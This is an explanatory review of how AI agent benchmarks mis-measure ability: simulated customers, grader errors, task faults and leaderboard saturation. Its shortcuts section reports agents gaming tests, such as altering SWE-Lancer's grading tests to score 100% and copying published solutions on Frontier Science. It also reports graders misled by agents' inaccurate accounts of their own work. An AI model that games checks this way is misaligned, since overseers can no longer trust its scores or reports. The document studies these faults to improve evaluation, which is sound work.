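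To compare the models with people, they devised the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts. Four of these describe behaviour:

- D₁, communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- D₂, how much information the customer gives and how early
- D₃, clarification, meaning questions and signs of doubt or certainty
- D₄, reactions to errors, such as frustration or a change of approach

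Each part combines several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

The score is 100 when the figures for people and the model are equal. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score for that measurement is 100 × 2 × 1.0/(29.0 + 1.0), or about 7.

The fifth part concerns the agent's success rate. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

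ECE = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |success with simulator − success with people|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, and 0 would be a perfect match. The sixth part uses a survey that people and simulators filled in about the agent's work. MAE is the average difference between their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole index is then

(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE))/6

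The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing groups of participants with each other gave 92.7, which is a fairer ceiling than 100 because people differ.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
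| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Most of the gap comes from style and ratings. On success rate, the part that matters most for interpreting a benchmark score, DeepSeek-V3.1 is less than four points below people. The index can also rank simulators in the wrong order on this part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but its ECE was 0.081, the same as when people are compared with people. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a slightly higher index, 62.1, but an ECE of 0.339. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately, which is good advice for anyone choosing a simulator.

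Simulated customers mostly made the agent look more successful than it was with real people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8%. A company relying on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations and get about 36. The agent did worse than with people when the customers were played by four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attributed to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

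Better models don't reliably simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Prompting isn't an easy fix either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and act annoyed when things went wrong. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

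As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that a simulated customer can also make an agent look worse than it is. They recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks had six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five attempts the agent had passed when GPT-4o also played the customer.

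Overall, the agent passed 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulated customer. The differences were larger on some tasks. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

The first of these results comes partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some of the "0%" tasks therefore probably got that score by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in new attempts with any customer, human or simulated. Chance failures of this kind don't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of it.

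More worryingly, the error depends on who the customer is. The agent passed 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The agent's 50.0% pass rate with the simulated customer is therefore within a point of the real rate for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. Differences between the four countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

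An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference is larger than many between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

### Simulated users who break their own rules

A simulated user can differ from a real person and still work in a test, as long as it follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked whether simulators do this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, banking, airlines and retail. GPT-5.5 was the agent, and seven models played the customer. For each task, a language model wrote several criteria based on the customer's instructions, and the same model then judged whether the customer had met them.

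In 24.4% of the conversations the agent passed, the simulated customer had broken at least one rule. In one telecoms task, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did, and the agent still passed. Changing only the customer raised the agent's average score from 64.4% to 79.6%.

The simulated customer's most common fault by far was giving information before the agent asked for it. The success rate was only about 4 points lower on average when this happened. But the early information changed what the agent had to do, and the agent made about one fewer tool call in the conversations it passed. Straying from the goal, for instance by accepting an outcome that the instructions ruled out, was much rarer but lowered the success rate by more than 50 points.

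The 24.4% figure counts broken rules, and a simulated customer can break a rule while behaving realistically. One opened with its name and phone number, as plenty of real callers would. Jain and Sandhu state that they measure obedience, not realism. Their judge also misses some faults. It found nothing wrong in 23 of 54 telecoms conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action on the phone.

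### Why agents do worse with people

Zhou and colleagues think that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents by being polite, cooperative and quick to volunteer what they know. One human participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full sentences, took three.

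The results from UserProxyBench suggest that early disclosure hardly changes the agent's success rate, while straying from the goal cuts it drastically. Simulated users may therefore make the agent look good more because they stick to the goal than because they disclose information early. Seshadri and colleagues have evidence that people stick to the goal less well. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator.

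The people in both studies were acting out assigned tasks, so the studies show how people behave once they have a goal, but not whether the goals are like those of real customers. Acting may also cause mistakes. A participant can misread the instruction and ask for the wrong keyboard, whereas someone who has bought a keyboard usually knows what is wrong with it. In that respect, real customers may be easier to serve than the participants were.

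Real customers are surely harder to deal with in other respects. Someone who has lost money on a cancelled flight may be angrier than a paid volunteer and less willing to accept the airline's policy. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly, which probably removed some of the most confused participants. So 63.6% is a better estimate than 77.8% of how the agent does with people who follow a script reasonably well, but it could be too high or too low for an airline's real customers.

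### Whether an easier simulation changes the ranking

An easier simulation needn't change the ranking, but it can do so if it removes a skill in which agents differ. Suppose agent A is good at drawing information out of a vague customer, while agent B rarely asks questions but makes few mistakes with the tools. With people, A might pass 70% of the tasks and B 60%. With a customer who explains everything at once, A might rise to 76% and B to 80%. The simulator would then have helped both agents and put them in the wrong order. (These numbers are invented.)

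None of the three studies of simulated users can show how often this happens, because each used only one agent when comparing simulators with people or with each other. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only to check whether the ranking of the simulators held, and without new human participants. They also mention *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study by Yao Dou and colleagues, which compared 18 assistants and found that simulators with detailed user profiles agreed better with human ratings. This study is closer to the right test, but its tasks were maths tutoring and writing, which don't involve changing a database.

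For websites, some direct evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested eight models on clean simulated sites and under each of six disturbances. The models' ranking on the clean sites has a rank correlation of 0.90 with their ranking averaged over the six disturbances, but only 0.73 with their ranking under unannounced double clicks alone. Pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score by almost 16 points but Claude Haiku 4.5's by fewer than 5. A clean simulation would therefore be a decent guide to which models are strong or weak, but not to which of two models with similar scores is better. This conclusion covers only these artificial disturbances, not live websites.

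For simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. The human check would need to be fairly large. Even with 495 human conversations per agent, as many as in their study, two agents with success rates near 64% would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

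## Whether passing a task requires doing it

A benchmark with realistic tasks and a faithful simulation must still grade each run correctly. If an agent can pass without doing the task, or fail after doing it properly, the success rate measures something other than competence.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded.

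WebForge's wedding task shows the difference between task validity and outcome validity. Only one venue on the site can be booked, so an agent that can't tell the venues apart may still book the right one. If the task is meant to test venue choice, that is a fault in task validity. If the grader accepted any confirmation code, an agent that booked the wrong date would also pass, which would be a fault in outcome validity. WebForge avoids the second fault by giving wrong bookings a different code.

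Zhu and colleagues turned the distinction into a list of checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results. SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, had a task validity fault because agents could alter the tests that graded them and score 100% without solving anything. WebArena had an outcome validity fault because its grader checked for the expected words in an answer and ignored whatever else the agent wrote. Together with an unchecked model grader on some tasks, this inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

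The faults in these seven out of ten benchmarks vary widely in severity. A single fault was enough to count, and the effect ranges from a few percent of the score in WebArena to all of it in SWE-Lancer. Some faults also lower scores. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

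The two kinds of validity can be hard to separate. The agent that returned nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because a correct refusal and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks not requiring an explanation and partly to the grader not checking for one. Such faults can be repaired. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a revised version of τ-bench has corrected dozens of invalid tasks.

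### An audit of recorded failures

The checklist shows where scoring can go wrong, but not how often it does. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) examined what the agent had actually done in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

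They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%) the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%) the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
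| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

The errors can come from the grader, the environment or the task itself. One WebArena task asked for book recommendations from a forum, and the grader failed an agent that had listed all five books correctly. AssistantBench, whose handwritten questions require searching the live web, had no grader errors, but some agents ran into a captcha or a search engine that had stopped working. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

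WorkArena has the most procedural generation of the five, and it is the only one with no detected errors. Because its program sets the values for each task, its grader can check for the exact record that a successful agent should leave in ServiceNow. WebArena's grader often has to recognise a right answer in free text, which is much harder. The result supports using generated tasks whose end state is known in advance. With only 24 runs, though, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%.

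The overall figure is also rough. Its 95% interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong and one human group marked 20.2%. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved.

### Correcting a score for false failures

Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate s, and a share f of the recorded failures were really successes. If every pass was deserved, the true success rate is

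s + (1 − s)f

For an agent that scores 80%, the audit's f of 10.7% gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.107, or 82.1%. If 4.7% of the failures came from broken tasks that nobody could do, leaving those tasks out raises the figure further, to about 82.9%.

A correction of two or three points hardly matters for most purposes. But f isn't a fixed property of the grader. It also depends on how many genuine failures there are, and as agents improve, genuine failures become rare while the grader keeps rejecting some of the good runs. Let a be the agent's true success rate and e the share of successful runs that the grader rejects. Then

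f = ae / (1 − a + ae)

With e at 5%, chosen only for illustration, f grows like this:

| True success rate | Reported score | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

Applying the audit's 10.7% to the agent in the third row would raise its score from 90.3% to only 91.3%, well short of the true 95%. For agents near the top of a leaderboard, then, most recorded failures may be the grader's mistakes, and the audit has to be repeated for each new generation of agents.

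### Evidence that better agents lose more

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this pattern. Six experts on web agents labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. The table shows the WebArena results from the main part of the collection. The last column gives the minimum share of officially failed runs that the experts judged successful. It is calculated by dividing the gap between the experts' success rate and the official one by the share of runs that the official grader failed. The true share may be higher because the grader may also have passed some bad runs.

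| Agent's model | Success rate, experts | Success rate, official grader | Recorded failures that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | at least 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | at least 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | at least 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | at least 5% |

The two strongest agents lost by far the most. The formula explains only part of this, because the grader also rejected a larger share of their successful runs. One reason may be how they phrase their answers. An agent asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city might reply in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, and the grader fails it for not giving the name alone. An agent that tends to answer in sentences will lose more points this way than a terse one, regardless of ability.

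The grader gets both the scores and the order of the models wrong. It scores Qwen2.5-VL four points above GPT-4o, while the experts score GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL.

The July 2026 audit took its web runs from this same collection, so its results can be compared with the experts' labels. On WebArena, the labels imply that 24% of recorded failures were false, close to the audit's 21.7%. On WorkArena, the experts' labels were less favourable to the grader than the audit was. The experts counted 37 successful runs, of which the grader had accepted 34, so by their count three of its 30 recorded failures were false. The audit probably included at least one of those three, and if so, its reviewers and the experts disagreed about it.

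WorkArena++ is a bigger problem for the argument that record checks are reliable. Its workflows are checked in much the same way as WorkArena's tasks, but the grader accepted only 20 of the 52 runs that the experts considered successful. Lù and colleagues don't explain why. In a long workflow, a strict check has more chances to reject something harmless, but people reading screenshots also have more chances to miss a field the agent filled in wrongly. Two annotators who labelled the same WebArena runs agreed on 89.3% of them, so the experts' labels aren't perfect either. A known end state clearly helps with simple tasks, but the evidence for long ones is mixed.

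### Passes that experts reject

The experts also labelled the runs that the official graders had passed, which the audit left out. They agreed with 83.8% of these passes across the five benchmarks, so roughly one pass in six was undeserved. They agreed with every pass on WorkArena and with 20 of 24 on WorkArena++.

To allow for both kinds of error, let q be the share of passes that are deserved. The true success rate is then

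sq + (1 − s)f

The agent that scores 80% would score 2.1 points higher if its false failures were counted as passes. But if more than 2.7% of its passes are undeserved, its true success rate is below 80%. Checking only the failures therefore doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

The one-in-six figure comes from agents that failed most of their tasks. It would probably be lower for today's agents, because they produce fewer bad runs for a grader to pass by mistake. But stronger agents may be better at finding ways to pass without doing the work.

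### Language models as graders

A language model can read a whole answer instead of looking for fixed words, so it should reject fewer good runs. Lù and colleagues tested 12 model graders against the experts, and this is indeed what happened. But the models passed far more bad runs:

| Grader | Passes that were deserved | Successful runs that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Official scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
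| GPT-4o, given the text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| NNetNav's method | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No model grader reached 70% in the first column, often because the grader relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one shopping task, the agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the grader recorded a purchase.

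The last row also matters for task generation, because NNetNav uses a model grader to decide which recordings to keep. In this test, nearly half of the runs that its method approved were failures, even though Lù and colleagues used a somewhat newer model than NNetNav did.

Model graders were even worse at detecting side effects, meaning unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences, such as buying extra products. When the GPT-4o grader reported one, the experts agreed only 7.7% of the time. A script can do better if it compares the whole final state with the expected one, including the parts that should not have changed. Zhu and colleagues make this one of their checks.

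All these graders are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are much better at grading. But replacing a script with a model doesn't necessarily fix the ranking. On WebArena, the GPT-4o grader also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

### Shortcuts that agents can take

The errors described so far have mostly been accidents, but an agent can also pass by exploiting something in the test, whether or not it intends to cheat. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to score. The protocol includes the task, the grader, and everything the agent can see, change or get feedback from during the test.

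They separate three things that people often run together. An exposure is an available shortcut. The agent may or may not use it. If it does, the score may or may not be misleading, since an agent can read a hidden file and gain nothing from it. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the damage as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

They checked 2,385 runs from a range of benchmarks, mainly in programming and research. One of these is AutoLab, which has 36 research and engineering tasks. They found a shortcut in 24 of them:

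| Kind of shortcut | AutoLab tasks |
|---|---|
| The answer is publicly available | 4 |
| The agent can see answers or settings that should be hidden | 8 |
| The task's construction gives away the solution | 1 |
| Feedback from the grader reveals the answer | 0 |
| The scoring procedure has a loophole | 11 |
| None found | 12 |

Shao and colleagues summarise this as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of the tasks, but that figure counts all 24 tasks where a shortcut was available, whether or not an agent took it. In one, the agent reproduced a published solution and got full marks. In several others it ignored the shortcut and did the work, and for some the records don't show which it did. The 66.7% is therefore a good measure of how carelessly the tasks were built, but it greatly overstates how often agents cheated.

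Agents took shortcuts far more often on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems. Of 494 passing runs by two different models, 331 (67.0%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Runs that closely followed the paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Researchers normally look for relevant papers, so these agents may have reached the shortcut by working in the usual way. Copying of this kind is therefore a poor guide to whether they would tamper with a grader, but it makes the score just as misleading.

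These counts depend on a model that reviewed the records. In a trial on 53 hand-labelled runs from Frontier Science, it detected 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions as copying. The true number of misleading scores may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

Few of the tasks involve websites or desktop software, so the percentages don't carry over to benchmarks like WorkArena or WebForge, but the kinds of shortcut do. WebForge stores its confirmation codes in a form that an agent could read, which puts it in the second row of the table. Predictable construction is a particular risk for generated tasks, since a generator follows the same rules every time. In an example that Shao and colleagues deliberately built, a regularity in how the program arranged its data raised a score from 0.018 to 0.639. Such cases are the hardest to spot, because the agent's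 work looks legitimate to anyone who doesn't know how the generator works.

A shortcut that one agent doesn't use is still a fault in the benchmark, because a stronger agent tested later on the same tasks might use it.

### Judging the steps as well as the result

A grader that checks only the final state can't detect most of these errors. It also gives a zero both to an agent that fails immediately and to one that fails at the last step. *OSWorld 2.0* addresses the second problem by giving partial credit across about 27 checkpoints per task. Scripts check most of the checkpoints. Model graders, which answer yes-or-no questions, account for 11.53% of the total score. The team first tests these graders on examples of correct results and of incorrect ones that look similar.

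Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, go further and judge the run itself. One language model generated the benchmark's 305 desktop tasks, and another split them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, that must be completed in order. People removed unclear tasks and corrected the subgoals. They then labelled every step of recorded runs with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task, so the researchers use a model grader to test agents.

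The best grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second human. The model was much weaker at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, scoring 61.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 91.6 for people. It called subgoals impossible in 5.1% of its judgements, while people did so in 15.3%. It would therefore be a risky grader for tasks like WorkArena++'s impossible workflows.

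The 94.1% is also weaker evidence for the main score than it seems. An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal, so one wrong judgement can change the result. If the grader's errors were independent, it would judge all nine or so subgoals correctly in only about 57% of tasks. The errors surely aren't independent, because a misreading of one step often affects the next, but the main score depends on agreement about whether whole tasks passed or failed, which the paper doesn't report.

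Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer and involve more than twice as many applications, which could easily explain the whole difference. The gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of OSWorld passes that the agent got without doing the task.

Partial credit can change the ranking too. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks (77.7%) but only 86.7% of the subgoals, while GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks and the most subgoals (93.2%). The task score is more useful to someone who wants finished work, but the subgoal score might be more useful to someone who will check and finish the work. The three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places for subgoals, and the grader, also a GPT-5.6 model, may favour them. Wang and colleagues point out that the grader's own scores put it behind four other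 models on whole tasks, which is evidence against strong favouritism but doesn't rule out a mild kind.

The step labels do show wasted work well. Claude Opus 5 finished one task after taking 59 consecutive steps that had nothing to do with the goal. A check of the final state would have recorded an ordinary pass, but nobody would want to pay for those steps or leave an agent unsupervised while it took them.

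Judging steps can penalise a good agent for taking a different route. OSWorld-Pro assigns each subgoal a particular application, but agents often write code instead. OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state so that any valid route can earn full credit. Which method is right depends on the claim. An office that only needs a correct expense report can ignore the route as long as the agent does no damage along it, but a claim that the agent can operate the accounting software needs evidence from the steps.

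## What high scores mean once agents are trained on similar tasks

An agent trained on tasks much like those in a test can pass every task without cheating and still seem more capable than it is. MolmoWeb's developers, for example, generated training tasks to match WebVoyager. A good WebVoyager score from such an agent could mean that it can operate websites in general, or only that it can do the kind of task in WebVoyager. To find out which, researchers have to change the tasks and see how far the score falls.

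### Old tasks, new tasks and tasks from elsewhere

There are three kinds of task to compare:

- **Seen instances** are the tasks the agent practised on.
- **New instances** come from the same generator, with different values, pages or routes.
- **Tasks from another source** come from a different generator, from people who write tasks by hand, or from users.

An agent that does worse on new instances than on ones it has seen has probably memorised answers or sequences of clicks. If it does well on new instances but badly on tasks from another source, it may have learned patterns specific to the generator. But the other tasks may also be harder, so this drop is more difficult to interpret.

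The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen instances | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New instances, same generator | 60% | 88% | 88% |
| Tasks from another source | 50% | 50% | 75% |

New instances from the same generator reveal that agent A had memorised many tasks, but no number of them can distinguish agent B from agent C. On tasks from another source, C's score falls by 13 points, perhaps only because those tasks are harder. B's score falls by 38 points, which difficulty alone probably doesn't explain, though we couldn't tell that without C's score for comparison.

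D'Oro and colleagues' replay script is an extreme version of agent A. It passed most of OSWorld's fixed tasks but few tasks whose screens varied.

This way of testing became popular in research on video games, where researchers had often trained and tested agents on the same levels. In December 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, 16 simple games with levels generated by a program. An agent trains on a fixed number of levels and then plays new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. But Procgen's new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent could play a different game. WorkArena's random values have the same limitation.

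### From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

Hongliang He and colleagues (2024) built WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They rewrote some tasks from the older Mind2Web collection and gave them to GPT-4 as examples for writing more. People then checked the results. Most of the tasks are therefore generated, though without templates or a site graph.

Around the end of 2024, the developers of Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser, reported a success rate of 89% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues, in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), then tested it on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 human-written tasks on 136 live websites. It passed about 30%. Browser Use and many other recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, although OpenAI's Operator did.

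Some of this gap exists because WebVoyager is easy. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that relied on Google searches, and it passed about half of the WebVoyager tasks. If Browser Use also passed all of those tasks, its overall score of 89% means it passed about 78% of the rest. Easy tasks would then explain about 11 points of the 59-point gap.

Loose rules probably also explain some of the high scores. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found that about 15% had answers a model might already know or could find with a simple search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. An agent that failed on the intended website could also look for the answer elsewhere. They removed easy tasks, named the required site in each instruction and wrote clearer criteria for passing. Operator scored 68.6% on their version, compared with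 the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original.

Removing easy tasks can explain little of that difference. If Operator had passed all of the easy 15%, its score on the remaining tasks would have been about 85% ((87 − 15)/85). The other 16 points or so must come from the stricter rules, the replacement tasks, changes to the websites, or differences in how OpenAI ran and graded its test. So a score can fall substantially even when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones.

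The comparison with SeeAct is better evidence of tuning. Harder tasks should lower the scores of both old and new agents, but the newer ones should still score higher. Many of them didn't beat SeeAct, so some of the progress on WebVoyager apparently failed to carry over. Lenient grading by the developers could also produce this pattern. Browser Use runs on other companies' models, so any tuning to WebVoyager was probably in the program rather than in the model's training.

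WebVoyager itself is now close to saturation. The tracker gentic.news lists H Company's Surfer 2 at 97.1%.

The top score on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard is 42.33%, by SeeAct running on GPT-5. All the results are from 2025 because Princeton has stopped adding new models, so the leaderboard can't show how well current agents do. Scores also depend a lot on the program around the model, since GPT-5 scored only 32.00% in another set-up.

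### How OSWorld approached saturation

OSWorld's desktop tasks were written by people, but agents can still become tuned to them. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best model passed about 12% of the tasks. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* reported a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and in July an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2%. These scores aren't all strictly comparable, because the benchmark's developers released a corrected version in 2025 (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*).

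A score can rise because the model improves or because its harness does. The harness is the program around the model, which determines what it sees, which actions it can take and how many attempts it gets. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, allows some useful comparisons:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 100 steps instead of 15 | 42.9% | 62.9% |
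| Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs in Pointer's harness, which can also write code | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness makes ten attempts, and the system picks one | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaces Claude Sonnet 4, both with 100 steps and no special harness | 41.4% | 72.1% |

Changes to the harness and the number of steps can add 7 to 20 points with the same model. But in the last row the main change was the model, and the score rose by 31 points in about eight months. So a better harness can't explain most of that rise, at least for these models.

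General ability is harder to separate from training on similar desktop tasks. H Company's Holo3, a small model specialised for operating computers, scored 80.4%, well above the general-purpose Sonnet 4.6. Specialised training clearly helps, but it might have taught Holo3 to use a desktop or only to do tasks like OSWorld's, and more OSWorld scores can't show which.

The benchmark also no longer ranks the best models reliably. Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. With 361 tasks, a score near 85% has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Grading errors also matter more at this level, because they may account for many of the remaining failures.

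Sun Linjun, the founder of Intelligence Indeed, told Zhao Shinan of the news site Hangzhou Net (2026) that the company's 90.2% score came from its harness, not the underlying model. Sun also called 90% the point at which agents become dependable enough for industry. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so completing nine out of ten is weak evidence that an agent can handle an hour of office work.

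### What happened on longer tasks

People designed the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and the typical one is about 48 times as long. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at its release in June 2026, completed only 20.6% of them. Because the tasks are so much longer, this low score is much weaker evidence of tuning than the fall from 88% to 50% in the invented example.

Task length alone could explain a fall in scores even larger than the one observed. An agent that passed each OSWorld-sized piece of a task 83.5% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a chain of 48 pieces about 0.02% of the time (0.835⁴⁸). Real tasks differ because agents can correct mistakes and the pieces aren't independent. Still, the results by length fit this explanation, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

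The agents could mostly click, type and write code. They failed because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. The skills OSWorld tests seem to carry over to longer tasks, but those tasks also need skills it hardly tests.

### Two scores under one name

OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. As Epoch AI explains, the binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The best agent at release had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%.

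In August 2026, Simular reported 73% for its agent, Sai, on OSWorld 2.0. This was a partial score. Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks, according to the tracker run by Steel.dev. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistook the partial score for a completion rate and concluded that the agent could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. An office that relied on the article would expect Sai to fail about 27 of every 100 such tasks, rather than about 72.

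Later results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of 5 December 2026. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, hosts the leaderboard.

| Agent or model | Reported by | Tasks | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Sai | Simular | Release not stated | 73.0% | 28.25% |
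| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with extra fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release with extra fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | Release not stated | 69.56% | 39.25% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Leaderboard | Release not stated | 77.67% | 44.33% |
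| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Leaderboard | Release not stated | 68.31% | 31.43% |

The best binary score has more than doubled since June, from 20.6% to 44.33%. The leaderboard has no entries for the GPT-6 or Fable models, so the current best could be higher.

The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at every level of reasoning effort, with binary scores 3 to 13 points apart, and doesn't explain why. The two entries with the 13-point gap have the same listed settings. A plausible reason for the gaps is that the paired entries used different releases of the tasks. Anthropic warns against comparing its new results with earlier ones because both the tasks and the grading scripts had changed. Fixing faulty tasks can raise a score even if the agent hasn't improved.

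Opus 5's partial score ranges from 68.3% to 77.7%. In OpenAI's comparison on the offline tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores only 2.4 points higher than Opus 5, so anyone comparing figures from different reports could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

Some of the improvement since June is probably real. Even the lower entry for Opus 5 is almost 11 points above Opus 4.8's binary score, with the same effort setting, step limit and batching of actions. With only 108 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance could explain some of this difference but probably not all of it.

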